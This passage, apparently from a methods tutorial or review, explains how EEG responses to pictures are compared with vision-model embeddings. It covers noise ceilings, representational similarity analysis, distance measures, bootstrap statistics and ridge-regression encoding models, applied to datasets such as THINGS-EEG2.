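Gains in decoding also shrink quickly after the first few extra showings of a picture. Banville and colleagues found this when they varied how many responses to each test picture they averaged. More showings improved decoding with all four instruments. For EEG, the rank correlation between the number of showings and the score was between 0.33 and 0.72, depending on the dataset.

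The best published scores depend heavily on this averaging. In *RPA*, Jin, Song and Liu (2026) trained a program to identify which of the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2 a person was looking at. It was right 95.4% of the time, but each input was an average of 80 responses. With single responses it still beat chance, and its accuracy rose as more responses were averaged. An earlier program, NICE, scored 13.8% on the same test. A low decoding score therefore does not prove that the signal lacks the information, since a better decoder may find it.

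Averaging assumes that the brain responds the same way each time a picture is shown. Zhang and colleagues warn that the brain may respond differently to a familiar picture than to a new one. A picture shown 80 times will become familiar. Averaging also keeps any signal that recurs with the picture, even if it doesn't come from the brain. If people glance to the left whenever a dog appears on the left, averaging over 80 showings will preserve the voltage from their eyes just as well as it preserves the brain response. Karapetian and colleagues showed each picture for only 300 milliseconds, partly to limit such eye movements.

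### Estimating the noise ceiling

Since no model can predict noise, researchers compare its score with a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could be expected to reach on the same data. They can't compute the ceiling directly, because they never observe the noise-free response. Gifford and colleagues bracket it with the following procedure:

1. Randomly split the 80 responses to each test picture into two halves of 40, and average each half. Use the first half to score the models.
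2. For the lower estimate, treat the second half as if it were a model's prediction and correlate it with the first half across the 200 pictures.
3. For the upper estimate, correlate the first half with the average of all 80 responses.
4. Repeat with 100 random splits and average the results.

The lower estimate is too low because the second half of the responses is noisy, whereas a perfect model's prediction would not be. The upper estimate is too high because the average of all 80 responses includes the first half, so the two share some noise.

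With a noise variance of 40, each half has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The two halves therefore correlate at 0.50, which is the lower estimate. The upper estimate is 0.87. The true ceiling, which is the score of a perfect model, is √0.50, or 0.71. In general, if the halves correlate at ρ, the true ceiling is √ρ and the upper estimate is √((1 + ρ)/2).

The correlation between the halves, ρ, also gives the reliability of the full average through the Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.50, the reliability is 0.67, the same as the direct calculation for 80 showings.

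The gap between the lower and upper estimates becomes very wide when the data is poor. If the noise variance late in the response is 400, for example, the lower estimate is 0.09, the true ceiling is 0.30 and the upper estimate is 0.74. A model that scores 0.15 exceeds the lower estimate but reaches only half of the true ceiling. Papers that plot only the lower estimate can therefore make a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

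Researchers can also calculate a ceiling across people. For the lower estimate, they correlate each participant's data with the average of the other participants' data. For the upper estimate, they use the average of everyone's data. Individual differences then count as noise, which makes sense if the question is whether a model resembles people in general. These differences can be large. When Jin and colleagues tested their program on people whose data it had not trained on, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 35.5%, although they also changed some of the training settings.

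The noise ceiling depends on the experiment. Müller and colleagues showed ten people the same kind of outdoor scenes at three sizes and found that the ceiling was higher for larger pictures. The ceiling also varies between electrodes and over time, so a single value for a whole recording can hide that much of the recording is nearly all noise.

### Allowing for noise when comparing models

Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way, called attenuation:

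observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measurement × reliability of the second)

A vision model normally gives the same embedding each time it processes the same image, so its reliability is 1 and only the reliability of the brain data matters. When the comparison uses RDMs, researchers need the reliability of the EEG RDM, which they can estimate by comparing RDMs computed from each half of the data. This differs from the reliability of the voltages because each RDM entry combines two noisy responses.

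Attenuation may explain an odd result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where the EEG and MEG tables resembled each other less than either resembled the fMRI table. They suggest that EEG and MEG pick up different sources, or that both are noisy. Noise alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the true correlation between any two tables is 0.70, and the reliability is 0.2 for EEG and MEG and 0.6 for fMRI. EEG and MEG would then correlate at 0.14, but each would correlate with fMRI at 0.24.

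The same formula shows why it is hard to rank good models. Suppose an EEG RDM has a reliability of 0.25, and two vision models have true correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 with the noise-free RDM. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the models score 0.40 and 0.35, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

Suppose ten people took part, as in THINGS-EEG2, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.09 across people. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.09/√10, or 0.028, so the observed difference of 0.05 is 1.76 standard errors. With ten people, it would have to be 2.26 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11, which includes both zero and values more than twice the observed difference. The researchers would need about 28 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference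 of 0.05.

Dividing the scores by the ceiling of 0.5 recovers the true correlations of 0.80 and 0.70, but it doesn't make the result more significant. The average difference doubles to 0.10 and its standard deviation doubles to 0.18, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Dividing by the ceiling makes it easier to compare measurements with different amounts of noise. Suppose a model scores 0.35 at 110 milliseconds, when the ceiling is 0.71, and 0.21 at 400 milliseconds, when the ceiling is 0.30. The raw score falls, but the divided score rises from 0.49 to 0.70, so the model captures a larger share of the measurable response at the later time. The same correction helps researchers compare scores from different electrodes, people or datasets.

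The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling. If the reliability of 0.25 could plausibly be between 0.16 and 0.36, a raw score of 0.40 could correspond to a true correlation between 1.00 and 0.67. The problem is worst where the signal is weakest, because a small error in a small ceiling changes the corrected score a lot. A corrected score should come with the raw score, the ceiling and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both.

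### Activity that never reaches the scalp

Gifford and colleagues correctly interpret a score at the ceiling as meaning that a model explains all the explainable variance in the data, but those data are voltages at the scalp. The brain has far more neurons than a cap has electrodes, so many different patterns of activity produce the same voltages. For example, two patches on opposite walls of a fold can produce currents in opposite directions that cancel almost completely. Averaging would not recover this activity, and the split-half procedure would not detect the loss because the activity would be missing from both halves of the data.

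This could make the background-colour network look better than it is. Suppose the brain responds equally strongly to the colour of the background and to whether the object is an animal or a vehicle, and the photographs pair the two independently. Suppose also that the response to the object mostly cancels out before it reaches the scalp, so that it makes up only 1% of the signal variance there and the response to the background makes up the other 99%. A model that captured only the background would correlate with the noise-free scalp signal at √0.99, or 0.995. If the ceiling were 0.707, the model would score 0.704. It would seem almost perfect, although it had missed half of the brain's response. Even with unlimited showings, it would score only 0.005 below a model that captured both the background and the object.

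Real experiments can hide a difference in a similar way. Müller and colleagues made a version of their predictions that magnifies the centre of each picture, as the human retina does. It predicted the EEG better than the ordinary version when people viewed scenes about 50 degrees wide, which fill much of the visual field. It made no difference at any electrode on THINGS-EEG2, whose pictures are only 7 degrees wide. People's retinas are the same in both experiments, but the smaller pictures barely stimulate the outer part of the visual field, so those recordings could not show which version was more like a person. The two versions' scores would still have been equal after dividing both by the ceiling.

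A researcher who suspects that EEG is missing a distinction can look for it in other data, such as MEG or fMRI responses to the same pictures or people's answers to the odd-one-out task. If people reliably separate animals from vehicles in that task but their EEG responses separate only green backgrounds from grey ones, the EEG data cannot show whether a model has the human concept of an animal, no matter how close the model's score is to the ceiling.

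## Comparing the similarity structure of EEG and model responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with the EEG's, so it directly tests the claim about distances. RSA uses the model's embeddings without fitting them to the EEG data, so a model with the right information can still score badly if it weights that information differently.

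A typical analysis has six steps:

1. For each picture, average the EEG responses over its showings. At each time point, this leaves a pattern of one voltage per electrode.
2. Normalise the patterns for noise with the procedure from the previous section.
3. Compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of pictures and enter the distances in an RDM, one for each time point. With n pictures there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2 give 19,900.
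4. Feed the same pictures to the model and compute an RDM from the embeddings at each layer.
5. Rank the distances in each RDM from smallest to largest, then correlate the ranks in each EEG RDM with the ranks in each model RDM.
6. Estimate how much the correlations would change with other people and other pictures.

Comparing 12 layers with the EEG at 100 time points gives 1,200 correlations. If the model had nothing in common with the EEG, about 60 would still pass a 5% significance test, so researchers also need to correct for the number of tests.

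### Choosing a distance

There are four common ways to measure how different two response patterns, x and y, are. They differ most in how they treat noise:

| Distance | How to compute it | Typical result if the brain responds identically to both pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 1 minus the correlation between x and y | Between 0 and 1, and higher with more noise |
| Squared Euclidean distance | Sum of the squared differences between x and y | Above 0, and higher with more noise |
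| Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance | Product of the differences between x and y in two separate halves of the data, after noise normalisation | 0 on average |
| Classifier accuracy | Share of new responses that a classifier assigns to the right picture | 50% on average |

Noise inflates the ordinary Euclidean distance because the differences are squared. If the measured patterns are x + e and y + f, where e and f are independent noise, the expected squared distance is

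E‖(x + e) − (y + f)‖² = ‖x − y‖² + E‖e‖² + E‖f‖².

The last two terms are never negative, so they can only add to the squared distance. Suppose there are 64 electrodes and, after normalisation, the noise in a single response has a variance of 1 at each. Each picture's average over n showings then adds 64/n to the squared distance. Two pictures that evoke exactly the same brain response would appear to have a squared distance of 32 after 4 showings each and 1.6 after 80.

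The bias changes the ranks on average only if it differs between pairs. It can differ because researchers usually discard responses spoiled by blinks, which leaves more usable responses for some pictures than for others. Suppose the true squared distance is 10 between dog and cat and 12 between dog and car, and that 80 responses are usable for the dog and the car but only 20 for the cat. The expected measured distances are 10 + 64/80 + 64/20 = 14.0 for dog and cat and 12 + 64/80 + 64/80 = 13.6 for dog and car, so the cat now seems further from the dog than the car does.

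Cross-validation removes this bias. Researchers split the responses to each picture into two parts, A and B, and compute

d² = (x − y)_A Σ⁻¹ (x − y)_Bᵀ,

where Σ describes the noise at the electrodes, as in the previous section. The noise in part A is independent of the noise in part B, so their product averages zero. Some estimates come out negative when the true distance is small. Researchers should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would bring back an upward bias. If they have already normalised the patterns, they can leave out Σ⁻¹, and the result is the same as a cross-validated Euclidean distance.

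Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, compared these options on recordings of 16 people who each saw 92 objects in two sessions. The ordinary Euclidean distance stayed high long after 100 milliseconds, although classifiers became less and less accurate at telling the objects apart. The cross-validated distance fell with that accuracy. The researchers also measured reliability by correlating the RDMs from the two sessions. Cross-validating the Euclidean distance lowered this correlation by only 0.005, which was not statistically significant.

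Noise normalisation raised the reliability of the RDMs by 0.07 on average, and in most cases it mattered more than the choice of distance. Much of the benefit came from giving noisy sensors less weight. Guggenmos and colleagues found that estimating the noise only from the period before each picture appears made the RDMs less reliable. Normalisation also gives the distances a clearer meaning. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that an RDM computed after normalisation captures the information available to any linear readout.

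The correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, which is useful if some pictures evoke larger voltages than others. Noise pushes it towards 1. If signal and noise have equal variance, two identical brain responses correlate at 0.5 and so appear 0.5 apart. Another problem is that all pictures evoke a partly similar response. In the MEG recordings, this shared response made all the patterns more alike, so correlation distances fell after the pictures appeared. The correlation distance produced the most reliable RDMs, but it lost its advantage over the Euclidean distance when Guggenmos and colleagues subtracted the average response. Some of its reliability therefore came from the shared response, which doesn't help tell the pictures apart.

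Classifier accuracy is easy to interpret, but it counts only right and wrong answers, so it discards information about how different two responses are. It also stops rising at 100%. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), an fMRI study of finger movements, reports decoding accuracy close to that limit and also uses cross-validated Mahalanobis distances. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* found in simulations and four fMRI datasets that continuous distances are substantially more reliable than classifier accuracy. Guggenmos and colleagues found the same with MEG, although weighting each answer by the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost reliability.

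For most comparisons between EEG and a vision model, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance is therefore the best default. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (2025), researchers randomly divided the responses to each condition into five groups, averaged each group and normalised the noise. They then calculated the distance between two conditions as the product of two estimates of their difference, one from four groups per condition and the other from the remaining group. They repeated this with 20 random divisions and averaged the results.

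The model's embeddings contain no measurement noise, so its RDM doesn't need cross-validation.

### Correlating the two RDMs

EEG distances and model distances have different units, and there is no reason to expect a straight-line relationship between them. Spearman's correlation doesn't assume one, because it is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the distances. It equals 1 whenever the EEG and the model put the pairs in the same order.

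Here is an invented example with four pictures:

| Pair | EEG distance | Model distance | EEG rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog–car | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog–bus | 0.90 | 0.70 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat–car | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| Cat–bus | 0.85 | 0.95 | 5 | 6 |
| Car–bus | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14. Spearman's correlation for six pairs is 1 − 6 × 14 / (6 × 35) = 0.60, which looks like fairly good agreement.

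But the agreement comes entirely from the split between animals and vehicles. In both systems, the two smallest distances are dog–cat and car–bus. Across the four pairs that combine an animal with a vehicle, the correlation is −0.20, so there is no evidence of agreement beyond the coarse split. Nor does this show that the model has the order backwards, since a random ordering of four numbers gives −0.20 or lower 11 times out of 24. If the dog and cat were on grass and the car and bus on a road, the background-colour network could produce the same score.

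Shuffling the picture labels on the model's RDM shows how weak the evidence is. Of the 24 ways to assign four labels, the eight that keep the animals together and the vehicles together all give a correlation of at least 0.60, and the other 16 give less. A score this high would therefore occur by chance a third of the time. With 200 pictures, the same test can easily rule out chance, but the coarse split between animals and vehicles can still produce most of the score. Researchers can check this by also computing the correlation separately for animal pairs, vehicle pairs and mixed pairs. These subsets contain a narrower range of distances, so each needs its own noise ceiling.

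Ties can make a crude model look better than a detailed one. Suppose a second model gives dog–cat and car–bus the same small distance and the other four pairs the same large distance. If tied distances share their average rank, this model scores 0.83 against the same EEG data. Schütt and colleagues provide a version of Spearman's correlation, ρₐ, that removes this advantage. It is the average score when ties are broken at random, which is 0.69 here.

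### Leaving out the diagonal

The diagonal of an RDM contains each picture's distance from itself, which is zero for ordinary distance measures. If researchers include the diagonal when comparing two RDMs, the shared zeros make the RDMs correlate even if they have nothing else in common. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) demonstrates this with simulated data.

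Including the diagonal inflates the correlation between RDMs more when there are fewer pictures. For two unrelated RDMs of four pictures, including the diagonal along with the six pairs gives an expected Spearman correlation of 0.77. This falls to 0.08 for 72 pictures and 0.03 for 200, though even 0.03 matters if the real correlation is small.

Researchers can still use the diagonal to measure reliability by comparing two separate averages of the responses to the same picture and entering the result there. They must leave the diagonal out when they compare the EEG with the model, and they should use only one of the two triangles beside it, since both contain the same distances.

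### Generalising to other people and other pictures

The 19,900 distances between 200 pictures are not independent, because each picture contributes to 199 of them. One unusual picture can shift all 199. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would treat the distances as independent and make the result look far more certain than it is.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes two better tests. The first shuffles the picture labels, as in the four-picture example, and shows whether the EEG and model RDMs are related for the people and pictures in the experiment. The second computes a correlation for each person and tests whether the correlations tend to be above zero. The second test supports conclusions about people outside the experiment, but the toolbox requires at least 12 participants for it, two more than THINGS-EEG2 has.

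Neither test shows whether the result would hold for other pictures. This matters especially when comparing two models, because one may happen to do better on the chosen pictures. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good across 1,000 conditions (the equivalent of pictures here), then compared them on a smaller random sample. Tests that accounted only for differences between people often gave a false positive, favoring one model. The false-positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people instead of the intended 5%. Adding people made the average for the sampled conditions more precise, so a chance advantage on those conditions was more likely to be statistically significant.

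Their solution uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. With 200 pictures, researchers draw 200 at random from the original set, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recompute the score. They repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. When a picture appears more than once, they leave out the distances between its copies, for the same reason that they leave out the diagonal.

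Resampling people and pictures together seems the obvious way to generalise to both, but it counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose the variance of a score is made up of 1 unit from the choice of people, 2 from the choice of pictures and 3 from noise, which makes 6 in total. Resampling only people gives an estimate of 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only pictures gives 2 + 3 = 5. Resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 3 × 3 = 12, twice the true value. Schütt and colleagues combine the three estimates so that the extra noise cancels:

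corrected variance = 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6.

In their simulations, the corrected method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 pictures. THINGS-EEG2 has enough test pictures but only ten people. Researchers can still resample its pictures to draw conclusions about how those ten people would respond to similar pictures. THINGS-EEG meets both thresholds, with 50 people and 200 repeated pictures, although each person saw each of those pictures only 12 times. The simulations imitated fMRI data, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for EEG.

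In either dataset, "other pictures" means pictures chosen in the same way. If nearly all the animals in the test set stand on grass, nearly all the animals in every bootstrap sample will too.

### Comparisons with vision models

An influential 2016 study compared the MEG and fMRI responses of fifteen people with the responses of an eight-layer network trained to classify objects. The participants viewed 118 photographs, each of a different object on a natural background. Every layer's RDM correlated with the MEG data. The correlation tended to peak later for deeper layers, between about 100 and 160 milliseconds, but this relationship was modest (R = 0.35). In the fMRI data, the early layers matched areas at the back of the brain, and deeper layers matched areas further forward.

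A network with random weights also correlated with the MEG data, although it did worse than the trained network after about 166 milliseconds. A positive RSA score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned human-like categories. Researchers should also report the score of an untrained copy of the model, because the gap between the two scores is better evidence about what the model learned.

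EEG can also reveal category structure without a vision model. In *A Representational Similarity Analysis of the Dynamics of Object Processing*, Kaneshiro, Perreau Guimaraes and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG responses to 72 pictures, a dataset that Kilgallen and colleagues later re-examined. There were 12 pictures from each of six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, fruit and vegetables, and inanimate objects. The researchers trained a classifier on single EEG responses and used its mistakes to measure similarity. Suppose it labels 40% of dog responses correctly and 20% as "cat", and labels 50% of cat responses correctly and 10% as "dog". Dividing each error rate by the correct rate for the same animal gives 0.5 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.32, so the distance between dog and cat is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

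The classifier identified the category 40.68% of the time (chance was 16.67%) and the exact picture 14.46% of the time (chance was 1.39%). Human faces were the most distinct category. The classifier often confused the fruit and vegetables with the inanimate objects, which suggests that they form one group in the EEG responses. The category accuracy is probably too high, because the same pictures appeared in training and testing. The accuracy for individual pictures is still sound, because that task was to recognise the same pictures again.

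Kong, Kaneshiro and Norcia (2019), in *Time-Resolved Correspondences Between a Deep Feed-Forward Neural Network and Human Object Processing*, compared the same recordings with VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16. With classifier accuracy as the distance, correlations began to rise at about 60 to 70 milliseconds for every layer. They peaked at about 120 milliseconds for shallow layers and 150 to 160 for deep ones. Deeper layers also peaked later with the cross-validated correlation distance, but not with the cross-validated Euclidean distance. Because this result depends on the choice of distance, it is weak evidence about the order of processing.

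The correlations were also far below the noise ceiling, so noise in the EEG could not explain the poor match. Kong and colleagues concluded that the model was inadequate. In an unfitted comparison, however, a poor match may mean that the model lacks the relevant features or only that it gives them the wrong weights.

Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, found a similar shortfall with scenes. Thirteen people viewed 2,250 photographs from 30 categories while 256 electrodes recorded their EEG. All the photographs had the same average brightness and contrast, so differences in these averages could not produce a match. The researchers averaged the responses within each category and computed an RDM for each electrode from its pattern of voltages over 40 milliseconds. They compared these RDMs with those from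 an eight-layer network trained to classify scenes.

All eight layers together explained at most 10% of the variance in the EEG RDMs, averaged across electrodes. Greene and Hansen put the maximum explainable variance at 48% to 54%, so the network would have captured about a fifth of it. In their discussion, they instead give the share as slightly less than half, which would fit the reported figures better if the 48% and 54% were correlations that had not yet been squared. Either way, the network failed to explain most of the explainable variance.

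The network's responses to outdoor scenes, especially natural landscapes, were more alike than the EEG responses were, and they separated indoor scenes from urban ones more sharply. Greene and Hansen suggest that this reflects the network's training, since only 29% of its training images showed natural landscapes. For checking a model's concepts, breaking down the errors by category is more useful than the overall score because it identifies the categories that need a closer look.

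More recent studies still find matches with unfitted embeddings. *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* (2025) used THINGS-EEG2 to test CLIP and ResNet, an image classifier. ResNet's early layer matched the EEG from 40 to 280 milliseconds, and its late layer from 80 to 300. CLIP's late layer matched it from 70 to 300 milliseconds. Because early and late layers match the EEG at largely the same times, it is hard to link a layer to a particular stage of human vision.

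In *Rapid computation of high-level visual surprise* (2025), an early layer of a vision network matched EEG responses from 74 to 640 milliseconds, and an untrained version of a deep layer did not. The matches in THINGS-EEG2 ended sooner, possibly in part because of its fast pace. But a language model's word embeddings also matched the EEG, as did a table that only separated animate from inanimate things. As in the four-picture example, a significant correlation may reflect little more than one broad distinction, so researchers should check whether a vision model explains anything that such a table does not.

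A low correlation is also hard to interpret. In *CORTIVA*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained decoders on the THINGS-EEG2 recordings, and the decoders picked the right picture from 200 candidates 73.5% of the time. In all ten people, the similarity structure of the EEG also matched that of image embeddings more closely at the back of the head than at the front. If a model's RDM correlated only weakly with the same recordings, the reason is unlikely to be that the recordings lack information about the pictures. Noise could make the EEG RDM unreliable, which would limit how high the correlation could be. The model could also contain the features that shape the EEG distances but weight them differently, which a comparison that doesn't fit the weights cannot detect.

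## Predicting EEG responses from model embeddings

RSA uses a vision model's distances as they are. An encoding model instead uses fitted weights to predict EEG voltages from the vision model's embeddings, and researchers test it on pictures they left out of the fitting. A good score on this test, called high neural predictivity, shows that the embeddings contain information about whatever varies in the EEG, but not that the vision model uses that information as people do.

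### Fitting the weights

For one electrode at one moment, the predicted voltage is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture's embedding. Researchers usually choose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

Here y lists the measured voltages for the training pictures, X has one row per picture and one column per embedding dimension, and w holds the weights. The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. The solution is

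w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, this is ordinary linear regression. The penalty matters most when an embedding has more dimensions than there are pictures, because many different sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, including its noise.

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each ordinary least-squares weight by s/(s + α), where s is the sum of that dimension's squared values over the training pictures. With α = 1,000, a dimension with s = 9,000 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with s = 250 keeps 20%. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the weights most for dimensions along which the pictures barely differ.

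Researchers choose α by trying several values on part of the training data. Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, tried 100 values from 0.001 to 10,000, separately for every person, electrode and time point.

### Which pictures to leave out, and how to score the rest

One option is to hold out pictures at random for testing. THINGS-EEG2 has ten training pictures of each concept, so holding out a random fifth would leave about eight antelope pictures for fitting and two for testing. An encoding model could then predict the response to a new antelope from the other antelopes, even if its weights fail for other kinds of object.

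The standard THINGS-EEG2 split leaves whole concepts out of training, so weights fitted on deer, goats and the other training concepts must predict responses to antelopes, which are held out. This test is stricter, and more relevant to broad concepts such as "animal".

To score the predictions, researchers correlate the predicted and measured voltages across the test pictures, separately for each electrode and time point. Gifford and colleagues used 17 electrodes over the back of the head and 100 time points, which gives 1,700 correlations for each person and model. They then averaged the correlations over electrodes to get a curve over time. This average depends on which electrodes are included. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues found that every model predicted the electrodes at the very back of the head best and those further forward poorly. Adding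 electrodes over the forehead would probably lower every model's average without revealing anything about the models.

### Information instead of geometry

RSA tests whether the geometry is the same in the model and the EEG. An encoding model tests whether the information is there, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Take the two systems from the first section that devoted 99% of their neurons to different signals. Their distances correlated at −0.48, but without noise an encoding model would score them equally, because it can give the weaker signal a larger weight. (Ridge regression penalises large weights, so in practice the geometry still has some effect.)

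This flexibility helps when a model has the right features in the wrong proportions, but it can also give a model credit for information it hardly uses. The background-colour network's embeddings might contain information about each object's outline that is too weak to affect its decisions. An encoding model could amplify that information and predict the brain's response to animals quite well, even though the network would still classify a cow in a car park as a vehicle.

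Another weakness is that the test runs only from model to EEG. Dimensions that predict nothing in the EEG get weights near zero, so having features that people lack, such as a watermark detector, lowers a model's score little. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites work that ran the test in reverse and found that brain activity does not always predict the model dimensions that help predict it.

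### The 2022 baseline

Gifford and colleagues tested four older networks that still serve as a baseline. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ResNet-50 is a much deeper image classifier. CORnet-S has feedback loops, and its designers named its layers after areas of the visual cortex. MoCo has the same architecture as ResNet-50 but learned without category labels.

For each network, the researchers combined the embeddings from several layers and reduced them to 1,000 dimensions with a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the pictures differ most. They then fitted ordinary regression without a ridge penalty, which was workable because they had 16,540 training pictures for only 1,000 weights.

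The predictions beat chance from 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared until the recording ended at 800 milliseconds. They peaked at 110 milliseconds, with correlations of 0.67 for AlexNet and CORnet-S and 0.66 for ResNet-50 and MoCo. When the researchers predicted the responses of a person whose data they had not used for fitting, the peaks fell to about 0.45. Much of the original correlation therefore depended on fitting the weights to the individual.

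Scores rose slightly as the embeddings increased from 100 to 500 dimensions and barely changed after that. Gifford and colleagues concluded that fewer than 100 dimensions accounted for most of the variance that the models explained.

### What the near-tie means for concepts

Four networks with different designs and training all score between 0.66 and 0.67. They may have equally human concepts, or the score may depend very little on concepts. The second explanation is more plausible at 110 milliseconds. MoCo was trained without category labels and still scored as well as ResNet-50. Gifford and colleagues also trained AlexNet networks from scratch to predict the EEG, without object recognition training, and these reached 0.68.

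A missing concept could have little effect on a model's score. Suppose the difference between animals and vehicles accounts for 2% of the variance that a model explains at 110 milliseconds. A model that scores 0.67 with this distinction would score 0.67 × √0.98, or 0.663, without it. This loss is smaller than the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Losing a narrower concept, such as "antelope", would probably lower the score even less.

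The networks also tie only on this measure. Gifford and colleagues used the predictions to identify which of the 200 test pictures had produced each averaged response. They used the 300 combinations of electrode and time point that their models predicted best, mostly between 70 and 400 milliseconds. CORnet-S was right 81.35% of the time, ResNet-50 75.9%, AlexNet 74.75% and MoCo 70.6%. So the networks' predictions differ, but their concepts may not, since colour and layout also help to identify a picture. Gifford and colleagues say that prediction accuracy doesn't show how the networks make their predictions. Researchers can run an analysis on simulated data to test whether it could tell two models apart, a check called model recovery.

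Models can differ more in how well they predict later EEG responses. Gifford and colleagues found that early layers best predicted the EEG before 200 milliseconds, and intermediate and late layers best predicted it afterwards. In their supplementary results, the models scored significantly below the lower estimate of the noise ceiling between 170 and 410 milliseconds, with the largest gap at about 210 to 220 milliseconds.

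Rong and colleagues examined what vision models might be missing at these later times. They had GPT-4V, a model that takes images and text, write five descriptions of each THINGS-EEG2 picture, then used a language model to turn the descriptions into embeddings. Predictions from CORnet-S, a vision model, were most accurate at 110 milliseconds, and those from the descriptions at 365. An encoding model that used both predicted the EEG responses better than one that used either alone. Randomly reassigning the descriptions to other pictures removed the improvement, so it came from their content.

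Adding only the object's name also improved predictions over CORnet-S alone, though less than adding the full descriptions did. The EEG therefore contains some information about the kind of object that the fitted weights could not extract from CORnet-S. This finding is much more relevant to concepts than the peak at 110 milliseconds. CORnet-S and the language embeddings also group pictures differently. For example, a streetlight and a scalpel were alike in CORnet-S, while a twig and a wooden peg were alike in the language embeddings.

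Rong and colleagues conclude that both kinds of prediction explained all the explainable signal at their peaks, because both reached the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. That claim is too strong, because a perfect model would score well above that estimate. If the estimate were 0.25, a perfect model would score 0.50, and a model scoring 0.25 would explain only a quarter of the explainable variance.

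### What an untrained network can predict

Gifford and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. These predicted a significant part of the EEG, especially at around 100 milliseconds, and the trained networks were only moderately better. Even random filters respond differently to edges, bright patches and their positions, so a weighted sum of many such responses can capture a lot of a picture's visual structure. As with RSA, a score that an untrained network can match is not evidence of learned concepts.

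Training makes more difference in brain areas important for recognising objects. For macaque inferior temporal cortex, Mahner, Lam and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.355 for trained models and 0.162 for untrained ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the models explained about 13% and 3% of the variance, nearly a fivefold difference.

Comparisons between trained and untrained networks can depend on the choice of analysis. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used RSA on fMRI responses to THINGS pictures and found that an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. Leutenegger has since added a note that the result is not robust. In a later analysis, the untrained network led by 0.030 but trailed by 0.011 after the model's units were put on the same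 scale. The trained network also did better under ridge regression, although the untrained network kept its lead with Euclidean distance. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces the claimed advantage to a normalisation convention.

A fair baseline uses the same architecture, layers, scaling and number of dimensions for the trained and untrained copies of the network. Researchers can then fit both sets of embeddings to the EEG response together and measure how much the trained copy adds to the prediction at each time point, much as Rong and colleagues did with vision and language. An average over the whole response would not show whether training helps at 110 or 300 milliseconds.

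### Thirty-two newer models

In *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (March 2026), Xiao, Lei and colleagues used ridge regression to predict EEG responses in the THINGS-EEG2 dataset from the embeddings of 32 open models. Most were large vision-language models, and three were vision transformers without a language component. The researchers averaged each model's embeddings over all parts of the image. Correlations between predicted and measured EEG ranged from 0.21 for LLaVA-v1.5 to 0.26 for InternVL3.5-38B. Layers 8 to 16 gave the best predictions, mainly between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the image appeared.

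Xiao and colleagues give no noise ceiling, so it is hard to say whether 0.26 is a good score. They compare the models only with shuffled data, which gave a correlation close to zero. This comparison shows that the predictions contain real information about the EEG, but not how much of the explainable variance they capture.

The scores also can't be compared with those from 2022. Gifford and colleagues predicted voltages at 17 electrodes using embeddings from several layers, and reported the peak score over time. Xiao and colleagues compressed each person's EEG into 256 dimensions before the regression and used the final layer of each model's vision component for their main scores. They don't specify which pictures they held out or whether any concepts appeared in both the training and test data.

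Noise could account for most of the gap. With the illustrative noise variance of 40 from earlier, a perfect model would score 0.71 against averages of 40 showings, as in the 2022 test, but only 0.30 against averages of four, as in the training pictures. A model that scored 0.67 with 40 showings would score about 0.29 with four. If Xiao and colleagues tested on held-out training pictures, their newer models could be as good as AlexNet and still score below 0.3.

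Their RSA scores, which range from 0.26 to 0.34, need similar care. Xiao and colleagues computed one RDM from the measured EEG and the other from the *predicted* EEG, after the regression had already adjusted the weights to fit the brain data. The scores therefore don't show whether the model's own distances resemble the EEG's, and the two systems with opposite proportions of the same signals would score equally well.

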